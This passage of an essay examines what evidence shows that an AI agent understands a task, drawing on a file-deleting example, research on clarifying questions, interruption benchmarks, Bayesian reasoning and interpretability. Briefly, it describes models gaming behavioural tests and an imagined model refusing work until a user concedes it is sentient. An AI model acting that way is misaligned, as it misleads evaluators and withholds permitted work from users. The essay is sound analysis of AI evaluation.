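For such training to work, the simulated user has to withhold details when a question is too general. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for questions in retail and airline customer service. They warn that if the simulated user reveals its goal whatever the question, the model can earn the reward with generic questions. Their simulated user gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

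Deng and colleagues also trained a version whose reward was a language model's rating of each question's quality. The agent completed 15.4% of the tasks with no clarifying questions, 13.2% with questions trained on the ratings and 17.8% with questions trained on the gain in information. The differences are small, as are the sets of tasks (115 retail and 50 airline), but they are what one would expect if questions that read well don't always help.

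### Is a trained question weaker evidence?

Developers optimise AI systems to ask good questions, which could make the questions poor evidence of understanding. But people also learn when to ask. A new employee who guesses gets corrected, and one who asks about everything gets impatient looks. We take the employee's later questions just as seriously, because the employee learned something about the work from being corrected. We would have less reason to if the employee had only memorised a list of intelligent questions to ask in the first week.

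How much a good question shows depends on what the training rewarded. If raters judged only whether a question sounded considerate, the model could succeed by asking the sort of question considerate people ask, and the question about signed reports would be weak evidence of anything more. A reward for getting answers that make the correct result more likely is harder to earn that way, because the model has to find out what is missing from the particular request. In that respect, a good question is better evidence after this kind of training.

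But nothing in CIGAsk represents how bad a mistake would be. It would give a question about the meaning of "old" the same reward whether the files were being moved to a bin or permanently deleted. If a model trained only with this reward asked before destroying the last copies, its question would be evidence that it had noticed the ambiguity, but not the danger.

It also matters whether the skill carries over to situations unlike those in training. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on a reward based on their combined score. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules of thumb for one domain. The transfer is evidence against a narrow rule, but both domains had the same three kinds of blocker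 and the same tool for asking. A broader rule about how information is hidden in such tasks might therefore also explain the improvement.

The CIGAsk model asked about only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge tests it hadn't trained on. So it hadn't learned to ask about everything, but these rates don't show whether it asked about the right questions.

### What happens in Claude Code

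The fullest figures from real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic suggests that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. This caution is justified, because an agent that simply asked more questions on big jobs would produce the same increase without noticing anything about a particular job. Many of the pauses also took little judgement. In 12% of them, for example, Claude Code was requesting passwords or access it lacked and could hardly have continued without.

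Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction, so some were presumably providing what the agent should have asked for, although Anthropic doesn't report how many. Claude classified the reasons for interrupting, and nobody could check the results against the conversations because of privacy protections. To learn whether Claude asked selectively, someone would have to compare jobs where it asked with similar jobs where it didn't, and see which went wrong.

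### The standard for infants and monkeys

Psychologists already make this comparison with infants and animals, who can't explain themselves. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (2016), Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider tested 20-month-olds. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to the box to open. On some trials the infant couldn't see where the toy went. Infants in one group could look to a parent for help, and they did so more often on those trials. When they pointed without help, they were right more often than infants who never had the option of asking.

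That last result matters because a child who looked to a parent at random would gain no such advantage. Robert Hampton used similar logic with rhesus monkeys in 2001. After seeing a picture and waiting, a monkey could take a memory test to try to win a favourite food, or decline the test and get a less attractive but certain reward. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't avoid. In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace let monkeys request hints while they learned sequences of pictures, but monkeys that used hints got a less attractive reward. The monkeys requested fewer hints as they learned the sequences.

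Critics have offered simpler explanations for results like these. In a task that involves sorting tones as high or low, an animal might learn that tones near the middle rarely bring food and avoid them without feeling unsure. In a memory test, it might similarly learn to decline after long delays. An animal or infant might also be reacting to its own hesitation when it looks around or presses another key. Researchers answer these explanations one at a time. Hampton's monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been avoiding difficult pictures. They also declined more often when he had shown them no picture to remember, even though the delay was no longer than usual.

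Someone could test the file-deleting agent in the same way by running it on a hundred folders, once with the question tool and once without. If its questions are selective, then without the tool it should make most of its mistakes on the folders it had asked about and get most of the others right. Here too, the agent may be relying on simple cues. Pu and colleagues observed that agents often guessed confidently when an instruction contained a vague phrase such as "the file", whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. An agent that asks only when a sentence is visibly incomplete will seem selective on such instructions, but it will miss the ambiguity in a complete sentence that could mean two things.

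The debate about animals is mostly about whether they monitor their own minds, but the user needs the agent to respond to the features of a situation that matter to her. Suppose the agent has no sense of being unsure and asks because a file is signed and has no other copy. By Hampton's standard, it would merely be responding to features of the situation. But if it also asked about the only copy of a photograph or a contract, and stopped asking once somebody had made a backup, it would be doing what she needs.

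## Does what the human says change what it does?

An agent can ask a good question and then ignore the answer. A user can test for this by interrupting the agent at a moment it didn't choose, such as halfway through deleting files from a folder. Nobody could have prepared a response to that exact state of the folder. Her message may change the goal (she only needs room for one video), a fact (the folder holds the only copies) or the time available (she has to leave in five minutes). An agent that understands the situation should keep the work that is still useful, drop the rest and undo what it can.

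Some interruptions should not change what the agent does. If the user mentions that the office is moving to another floor, the agent should carry on deleting the same files. An agent that changes course after every message is reacting to the interruption rather than to what the message means.

### After "keep the signed ones"

Suppose the user answers the agent's question by saying that signed reports must stay. The agent should keep those and go on deleting the others. Stopping altogether would be safe, but it would leave work she still wants unfinished. The agent also has to find out which reports are signed, perhaps by opening them. A filter that skips any file with "signed" in its name would keep "unsigned_draft.pdf" and delete a signed report whose filename doesn't include the word.

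The files it has already deleted are a harder test. Taken literally, "signed reports must stay" covers only the reports that are still there, but her reason for wanting them presumably applies just as much to the ones deleted a minute earlier. The agent should look in the bin, restore the signed reports and leave the rest there. If it deleted them permanently, it should look for a backup and tell her at once which ones are gone, since she may have copies in her email.

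Giving the agent a similar folder a week later tests whether it took her answer as a remark about one folder or as a sign of what she cares about. If she asks it to clear out old invoices, it should at least check whether she wants to keep the signed ones. It should also notice if the folder contains only duplicates, because then the signatures may not matter. A failure is hard to interpret, though, because the agent won't have her correction unless someone saved it in notes that the agent reads.

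### New information in the middle of a thought

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether models can take in a change while they are still reasoning. They first let a model finish a problem to measure the length of its written reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off at a set point between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. The problems included programming tasks and mathematics, from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition.

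To make the correct answer depend on the message, the researchers altered each problem and used the message to restore the original. One altered problem described a triangle with two sides of 10 units and a third side whose length was a prime number, and asked for the smallest possible perimeter. The message changed the two sides to 8 units, allowed any whole number for the third and asked for the largest perimeter. A model that used the message should answer 31, while one that ignored it would answer 22. Models that saw only the altered problems almost never gave the original answers, so they probably weren't recalling those answers from training.

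Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. For interruptions 30% of the way through, Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the update-related errors to "self-doubt", in which the model questions the update and fails to use it. In one programming problem, the update changed the lowest score a jury could award from 0 to 1. The model had been instructed to expect updates and use them, but it repeated the correction, wrote that the original problem had a different range, and went back and forth between the two.

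GPT-5 sorted the errors into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. The 80% figure doesn't apply equally to every model, because GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, showed very little of this doubt.

Models also handled time pressure badly. When a message asked them to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost immediately on the harder tasks, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws won a prize and that one of them won the grand prize. The chance that a winning draw won the grand prize was therefore 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, the model wrote down both figures correctly but divided them wrongly and got 1 in 105. The larger version of GPT-OSS rushed more often than the smaller one (52.8% against 30.7%). If the file-deleting agent had only five minutes left, it should leave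 the doubtful files alone, but if it rushed, it might stop checking for signatures instead.

### Did the models misunderstand the update or mistrust it?

Wu and colleagues found a partial remedy. After the update, they added a short statement in the model's own voice that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the AIME and the programming tasks. A paraphrase worked about as well.

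This suggests that many of the failures came from the format. The main tests put the update between tags inside the model's own reasoning, where a user's words don't normally appear. A cautious model has some reason to doubt a strange passage there, since it could have come from anyone. In the prefill experiments, researchers counted it as a success when a model noticed words it hadn't written. Wu and colleagues also tried ending the reasoning and putting the update in an ordinary user message. The models did better than with the bare tags, though slightly worse than with the added guidance. If a sentence about who sent a message is enough to restore a model's score, the model could presumably already work out what the message implied.

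The guidance confirmed where the update came from, but it also included an instruction to revise the reasoning, which a system that understood the situation should have done unprompted. Some of the loss remained on the harder problems even with the guidance, when the model had little reason left to doubt the update's source. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, lost up to 75% of its accuracy after updates even on the easier problems, while versions with 8 and 32 billion weights kept theirs. Mistrust explains the easy cases well, but on the hard ones, models seem to have trouble working out which parts of a long chain of reasoning the update has overturned.

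The models reused some of their work, and with the guidance they usually needed less total reasoning than if they had started over. On the programming tasks, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of the reasoning it needed without an update.

The main tests used open-weight models, because companies that sell access to their models don't generally let outsiders edit the reasoning partway through. For GPT-5.4-Mini, Wu and colleagues switched off the internal reasoning and had the model write its thoughts as part of its answer. The model showed the same kinds of failure, but it doesn't normally reason this way. The figures may therefore be too pessimistic for the strongest current models. An agent such as Claude Code also reads a user's correction between commands, as an ordinary message, so the unfamiliar format should be less of a problem for it.

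### Users who change their minds

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests this more ordinary situation with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Partway through each task, a simulated user adds a detail, corrects a mistake or withdraws a requirement. By default, the message arrives once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run.

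Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, and its actions clearly depended on what the user had said. When the user added a detail, it completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it had to meet the same final request without receiving the detail. When the user corrected a mistake, it completed more than half of the tasks, compared with almost none without the correction. Mistral Large 3 completed less than a quarter of the tasks with an added detail.

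The gap was smaller when the user withdrew a requirement, because agents that were never told about the change still succeeded fairly often. For example, someone who stops insisting on free delivery may still be happy with a product that has it. Success after a withdrawn requirement is therefore weaker evidence that the agent registered the message.

We can't attribute all the failures to the interruptions, because no agent attempted the tasks with complete instructions from the start, and some tasks may have been too hard. The paper also overinterprets some small differences. It describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as confused by a third message because its success rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, but with 165 tasks, that is a difference of one task.

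It also reports that stronger models do better when the interruption comes late, while weaker models do worse. Opus improved from 47% with an early message to 57% with a late one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. The evidence for the weaker models is unreliable, because the table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek identical results at three of the four positions, which is almost certainly a copying error.

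One example from the map website closely resembles the worry about the old reports. The user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. An agent that handles this well changes the starting point, recalculates the routes on the site and reports the new times. In the failed run, the route still begins at the old starting point, so the times are for the wrong journey. An agent can fail this way even after acknowledging the change, and a user who saw only its reply would think it had understood.

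InterruptBench tests undoing very little, because its interruptions never invalidate what the agent has already done. A high score wouldn't show that an agent would think to look in the bin.

### When information comes too late

An agent may also fail because the message came too late for any agent to act on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of information falls as a job goes on. They used 84 tasks that each lacked some information, and supplied it at points between 10% and 90% of the usual number of actions, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it sooner. Up to four models had three attempts each. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded when the missing information was the goal or an input, such as where to find the data.

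| Task and missing information | Told at the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Short tool-use tasks, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Software repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Software repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the short tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal halfway through did barely better than agents that never learned it. In the software tasks, learning the goal even 90% of the way through still helped a great deal. Gulati and colleagues claim in their summary that getting information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than getting none, but their software results contradict this. The numbers are also noisy because each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which is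 probably why some agents appear to do better when told at 10% than when told at the start.

The difference between the two kinds of task may come down to how easily an agent can revise its work. A programmer can go back and edit code, but a tool-use task of six to twenty actions may be practically over by the time the message arrives. Gulati and colleagues express the general idea as a limit:

value of information at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

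where C(t) is the share of the work that the agent has already committed to without the information. If there were ten signed reports and the agent has deleted seven, the user's message can save at most three, or 30% of what it could have saved at the start. But the limit assumes that nobody can undo what the agent has done. If the seven reports are in the bin, an agent that thinks to restore them can save all ten.

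In one of their examples, two of three models had committed to the wrong file format by halfway through the task and had to throw away three to five actions. In another, agents that didn't know which table held the customer records explored the database, and what they learned remained useful. In a third, agents that learned midway that a budget report should be in thousands converted the figures they had already produced, and some introduced rounding errors. A fair judge would compare an agent with what a competent person could still have done at that point. If a report had been permanently deleted, that person might only be able to admit the mistake.

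### How do people know they have been understood?

People usually find out that someone has misunderstood them before that person does something harmful, such as deleting the wrong files. The psychologist Herbert Clark explained how they do this with the idea of common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and to have agreed. What a speaker says becomes part of the common ground only when there is enough evidence, for the purpose at hand, that the listener has understood it. A nod may be enough in small talk, but a pilot repeats a clearance back to the control tower.

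*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) draws on Clark's account to argue that language-model agents often skip this step. In one example, an agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed", but they have different time zones in mind. They carry on "as if understanding and agreement have been reached". The reply is good conversation, but it shows only that the message arrived. A reply of "2 PM in Boston, so 7 PM in London" would have exposed the mismatch.

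When the user says to keep signed reports, "Understood, I'll keep them" is similarly weak evidence. "I'll keep any report with a signature on it, and restore the four I've already moved to the bin" is better, because the user can see what the agent takes "signed" to mean and object if it's wrong. The agent doesn't have to spell out everything, though. İnan and colleagues point out that people save effort by being vague when they share enough background and can easily repair a misunderstanding. Vagueness works for arranging a meeting that the parties can move, but it's a poor policy for files that the agent is about to destroy.

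Their paper is a conceptual argument and has no experiments of its own. They mainly propose that designers give agents an explicit record of what both sides have agreed, separate from what the agent has only inferred. If the harness stored "keep signed reports" as an agreement, the instruction would be less likely to disappear when the harness condenses a long record into a summary.

Common ground also lets people say less later. İnan and colleagues cite a study in which people discussed pictures over several rounds, and their descriptions grew shorter as they reused expressions from earlier rounds. The user might likewise say "same rule as last time" about the folder of invoices. If the agent then leaves the signed invoices alone, that is better evidence of common ground than its earlier assurance.

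### When the reply and the action disagree

An agent that replies well and then does the wrong thing, like one that acknowledges Randyland but reports the old route, may be better at conversation than at understanding the situation. The user should first rule out other causes, such as a command that was already running when she typed or a summary that left out her instruction. If the agent had her message in its context and could have acted on it, its assurance came from dialogue competence and gave her little information about the files.

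An agent can also reply poorly and then do the right thing. Suppose it answers "Continuing with cleanup", which sounds as if it has ignored her, then restores the four signed reports and skips the rest. It has shown some understanding of the situation but very little conversational skill. One such success might be luck, for instance if the only reports left on its list happened to be unsigned, but it would be hard to find the right four in the bin by accident.

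If both the reply and the action are wrong, she has no evidence of either ability. The agent may still have them, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested often recovered once assured that an update was genuine. She could stop the agent, repeat the instruction in a plain message and see whether it does better.

Even a good reply followed by the right action can still leave doubt about whether the agent understood her. The crude filter on file names would do just as well if every signed report had "signed" in its name and the agent hadn't deleted any yet. To tell the difference, she could rename the files, or interrupt again after the agent had moved some signed reports to the bin. She could also mention that the company's lawyer keeps the signed originals and that these are only copies. The filter would still keep them, but an agent that understood why she wanted them should at least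 ask whether the rule still applies.

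## How strongly does such a conversation count as evidence?

Suppose the agent explains itself well, asks about signed reports, and then restores the four it had already moved to the bin. The user should now be more confident that it understands her folder than she was before she interrupted it. How much more depends on how probable each of these things was if the agent understood, compared with how probable it was if the agent was only good at conversation. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines it with what she believed beforehand:

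posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a case like hers, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that the agent understands her folder, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that an agent that understood it would give a fluent, fitting reply with probability 0.95, and an agent with dialogue competence alone would do so with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so her odds rise to 0.26 and her probability to about 21%. The change is small because she would probably have got a similarly good reply either way.

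Then she renames the files so that none of their names contains "signed", and watches which ones the agent keeps. Suppose an agent that understands passes this test with probability 0.8 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.2. The ratio is 4, so a pass raises her probability that the agent understands from 20% to 50%. A failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and lowers it from 20% to about 6%. A garbled reply to her first question would have halved her odds, leaving her at 11%, so it would have been much stronger evidence than the good reply was.

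Ten good replies with a ratio of 1.06 each would raise her estimate to 30% only if they were independent. They aren't, because once she knows that the agent talks well, she should expect the next good reply whether or not it understands. The harder test has the same limitation. A second pass would raise her estimate from 50% to 80% only if the agent could have failed it for a new reason, and renaming the files again mostly repeats the first test.

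The user also has to decide what level of understanding the 20% refers to, because understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because of gravity. That counts as understanding in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar, although the child knows just as much in both places. The user might, for example, require the AI to act sensibly after nine out of ten changes to the facts. With a lower standard, her starting probability would be higher.

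### What training does to the ratio

The 0.90 in the first calculation is so high because developers train systems by rewarding apt explanations and considerate questions, so a system gets better at producing them whether or not it understands the situation. If nobody had trained systems on conversations like this one, she might have put the figure at 0.30, and the same reply would have raised her estimate from 20% to 44%. As training improves, the figure approaches 0.95, so the ratio approaches 1.

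The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a similar difficulty in detecting sentience, the capacity to feel, in an *Aeon* essay also carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023). Researchers look for sentience in animals by collecting markers, such as tending a wound, each of which makes it more probable that the animal feels pain. Andrews and Birch argue that this approach fails for language models because of what they call the gaming problem: a system without feelings can use human-generated training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. When Google's LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off, its training data already contained many fears that people had found believable.

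Publishing a test can spoil it in the same way. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that gives seemingly good evidence of sentience by refusing to write an advertisement for a soldering iron until the user accepts that the model is sentient. They point out that their own essay will soon be in the training data, so a later model could reproduce that refusal.

A published test of understanding has the same weakness. If developers train agents on tasks with renamed files, an agent that understands might pass with probability 0.95 and one that doesn't with probability 0.70. A pass would then raise the user's probability that the agent understands only from 20% to 25%. The agent that doesn't understand may have learned some accidental feature of the tasks. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a system that classified skin cancers successfully from photographs, partly by detecting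 rulers, which were less common in pictures of harmless growths. Similarly, an agent could pass many folder tests by keeping the largest files, if those always happened to be the ones worth keeping.

Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker that can be gamed offers no evidence, and The Ethics Blog (2025) takes the same view of behavioural markers of sentience in AI. Under the rule, this holds only if the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio may be close to 1 for a speech about fear, which a system could produce from text without feeling anything. But an agent that has trained on many folders can still fail in a new one, so passing is still some evidence.

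*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a dilemma for tests of consciousness that rely on conversation. A model that has read about consciousness may be repeating what it read, and one that hasn't presumably can't understand the test. Tests of understanding also have the advantage of avoiding this dilemma. The user's agent can have read everything written about files, as long as it hasn't seen this folder with this complication, and she can always invent a new complication and keep it private.

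She can also make the conversation more informative. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers observes that people easily got language models to claim consciousness and then to deny it, which made the claims poor evidence. She could run the same job twice, asking "You're saving space, aren't you?" in one run and "You're getting ready for the audit, aren't you?" in the other. If the agent agrees both times, it is following her lead. A merely agreeable system would be less likely to reject the wrong suggestion and point to something in the record that rules it out.

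### Evidence of what?

Two people can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it understood. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) separates the question of what understanding is from that of how anyone could tell that a model has it. The answer to the first question determines what evidence behaviour can provide for the second.

On an ability-based account, which is close to Dennett's view of belief, the restored reports are a small part of understanding itself rather than a sign of something else. People who hold this view still have to generalise from the cases they have seen to the ones they haven't. But if the pattern turned out to be wide enough, they would have no further question about whether the system understands.

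On a model-based account, understanding requires the right internal organisation, so the same reports are only indirect evidence, though enough of them can be strong evidence. After reports on fifty varied folders, someone who holds this view might be 95% confident that something inside the agent keeps track of files and their importance. But she could still change her mind if researchers examined the model's internals and found a collection of tricks that happened to work for all fifty.

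Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness may learn nothing from the exchange. If the agent would have behaved exactly the same way without being conscious, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her estimate will still be 20% after a thousand folders. Anyone who follows Searle in holding that a program can't understand merely by running starts with a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Someone who thinks consciousness helps produce flexible behaviour could use a ratio above 1, but would need a reason to think it does so in machines as well as in animals.

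Another folder may help settle these people's argument, but only if they expect the agent to do different things with next week's invoices. So it is worth first asking each of them which result would change their mind.

### We accept this from strangers

If a new colleague stopped halfway through clearing out a filing cabinet, explained what she was doing and asked about signed reports, nobody would need to watch her clear out fifty more before agreeing that she understood the job. Requiring that many trials of the agent looks like a double standard.

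The same rule can still apply to both cases, though, because the difference can lie entirely in how sure we were beforehand. If we are 99.9% sure that an adult colleague can understand an ordinary office job, her good reply barely changes that. If she failed a test with the same ratios as the one with the renamed files, we would still be 99.6% sure and would assume that she was tired. We believed she could understand offices before the conversation, because she has a brain like ours and grew up among people, and nearly everyone with that background has turned out to understand such things.

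Without this background belief, we are just as demanding with people. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook can ask the way to the station in perfect Finnish without understanding a word of the answer. Because we know how he learned the question, we wait to see whether he walks the right way before concluding that he understood.

The agent has neither our biology nor our upbringing, which removes a reason for starting at 99.9% but isn't a reason for starting at zero. Someone who wants to deny that the agent understands has to argue that biology or upbringing is necessary, not just that the agent lacks them. Andrews and Birch similarly think that if a computer copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron and showed the same signs of pain, the change from carbon to silicon wouldn't be an adequate reason to deny it precautions. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in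 animals*, objects that they haven't sufficiently addressed the relevance of the change of material. A language model is a much harder case than a copied brain, because its whole organisation is different.

Behaviour can count as evidence even in animals that are only distantly related to us. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and octopuses aren't raised as people, yet behavioural evidence helped to persuade the British government to recognise them in law as sentient. But in an interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch explains that you have to worry that a language model knows what humans find persuasive, which isn't a concern with a mouse.

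So how a behaviour came about matters more than whether the system is like us. The agent's apology for the confusion is weaker evidence of understanding than its choice of four particular files from the bin. People have written such apologies millions of times, and raters like to read them. The agent had no such examples to copy when choosing the files, so the user can give that choice more of the weight she would give to an animal's behaviour.

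### When a failure misleads

The likelihood of failure also needs to be estimated carefully, because a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when prompted to use that knowledge (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers showed babies a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Apparently, they expected unsupported objects to fall but had trouble holding on to their toys.

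A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure was much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak, because signing doesn't require speech sounds.

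Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticize researchers for applying this distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily point out that a model can succeed without competence, like a student who cheats, but seldom that it can fail despite competence, like a student who panics. They call overlooking the second possibility auxiliary oversight, and describe three kinds of outside factor that can cause such failures.

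A model can fail a test of an ability it has because the task makes an extra demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better by the second method, because a model can give the correct sentence a higher probability without being good at answering questions about grammar. Unequal preparation can also make models look less capable than they are. In one comparison, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice with feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

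Another factor is how much computation the model gets. An experimental model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars. The person needed bigger jars because something was too big, and the missing word named it. With the same weights throughout, the model preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. The third factor is interference, where another process disrupts a mechanism that works.

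The agent could fail the user's test for reasons like these. Perhaps it can recognise a signature but has no tool that opens scanned documents. Then even an agent that understood might pass only 30% of the time. If an agent that didn't understand would still pass 20% of the time, a failure would lower her estimate of the probability that the agent understands from 20% to 18%, instead of to 6%.

Millière and Rathkopf give two conditions that keep this from becoming an excuse for every failure. The extra demand must make performance worse, which someone can check by removing it, and it must be separate from the ability in question. Opening scanned documents is separate from understanding which reports the user needs, but noticing that she has changed her mind is not, because understanding a situation includes responding to changes in it. If the agent overlooks a correction that is plainly in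 front of it, nobody can blame an extra demand of the test.

People also tend to compare machines with an idealised human. Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" and discusses it in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of whether it is fair to ignore people's slips when we judge their grammar but count every slip by a model. Before faulting the agent for not asking about signed reports until she interrupted, the user might consider how many human office assistants would have asked at all.

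A separate mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability because it gets its results in an unfamiliar way. A model that adds by a general method no person uses can still add. They think human abilities are a sensible place to start, but that the human way of doing something shouldn't be part of the definition. The test is how general and flexible the method is, and finding out what the method is usually requires looking inside the model.

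### Looking inside

Beckmann and Queloz gather findings about the internal workings of language models for each of their three levels of understanding. For conceptual understanding, they describe a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, across different languages and descriptions, and when the model was shown a picture of the bridge. Only that bridge activated it most strongly. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affected what the model said, rather than just being active when the bridge came up.

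The example cited for understanding the state of the world is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, one move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Researchers could read the current board from the network's internal activity. When they changed a disc on this internal board, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The researchers had also kept a quarter of the possible games out of training, and the network still produced legal moves in those games, so it couldn't have memorised them.

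The example for the highest level, principled understanding, is the small network that learned clock arithmetic, this time on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its score on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it had developed a method that treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding 55 and 71 goes past the top and lands on 13. Testing it only on familiar sums would have shown no difference between the two stages. Testing it on new sums would have revealed the memorising, but identifying the method that replaced it required examining the network itself.

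A model may keep using simpler methods after it acquires a better one. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another responds to the name and promotes basketball. Other mechanisms can also override the better one. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but models are still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions", because other mechanisms respond to how implausible it sounds. The Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were good enough by then.

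The file-deleting agent might similarly have one mechanism that tracks which reports have no copies and another that treats any file with "final" in its name as important. The two would usually agree. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. That is true of success on ordinary cases, but a tester can choose cases where the two mechanisms would give different results, as the strange syllogisms did. She could include a file called "final" that has three copies and a file called "temp" that has none.

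Examining a model's internals matters most to people who think understanding requires the right internal organisation, since it gives them direct evidence of that organisation, which they otherwise have to infer. It also helps people who care only about behaviour, because a general mechanism is a better basis for predicting what the agent will do in an unfamiliar folder than a run of successes. Internal evidence is also harder to game as long as developers reward models for their output, but this advantage would shrink if they began to reward models for producing the internal measurements researchers look for.

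A model's internal states can also be used to check what it says. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers trained to detect a model's underlying beliefs from those states. The models, which had between 0.6 and 120 billion weights, tended to deny being sentient, and the classifiers indicated that these denials were sincere. But a sincere statement can still be wrong, and a classifier might similarly find that the agent sincerely believed it had been freeing up space, even if it came up with this explanation only after the user asked.

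Even good internal evidence leaves some questions unsettled. Findings from Othello, which has 64 squares and fixed rules, may not apply to a folder whose owner has a job, clients and habits that the agent may never learn about. Researchers still debate how reliably their main tool for finding features identifies the ones a model uses. A model may also have a suitable mechanism without having used it for the reply in question.

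A researcher could adapt the Othello experiment to the old reports by finding the internal state that marks one report as unsigned, changing it to signed without touching the text, and seeing whether the agent keeps that report. If it did, that would show more directly than any conversation could that the agent's record of signatures guides its commands. The researcher would then have to run the same experiment on whatever represents the user's reasons for wanting signed reports, and it isn't clear that anyone would know where to look.
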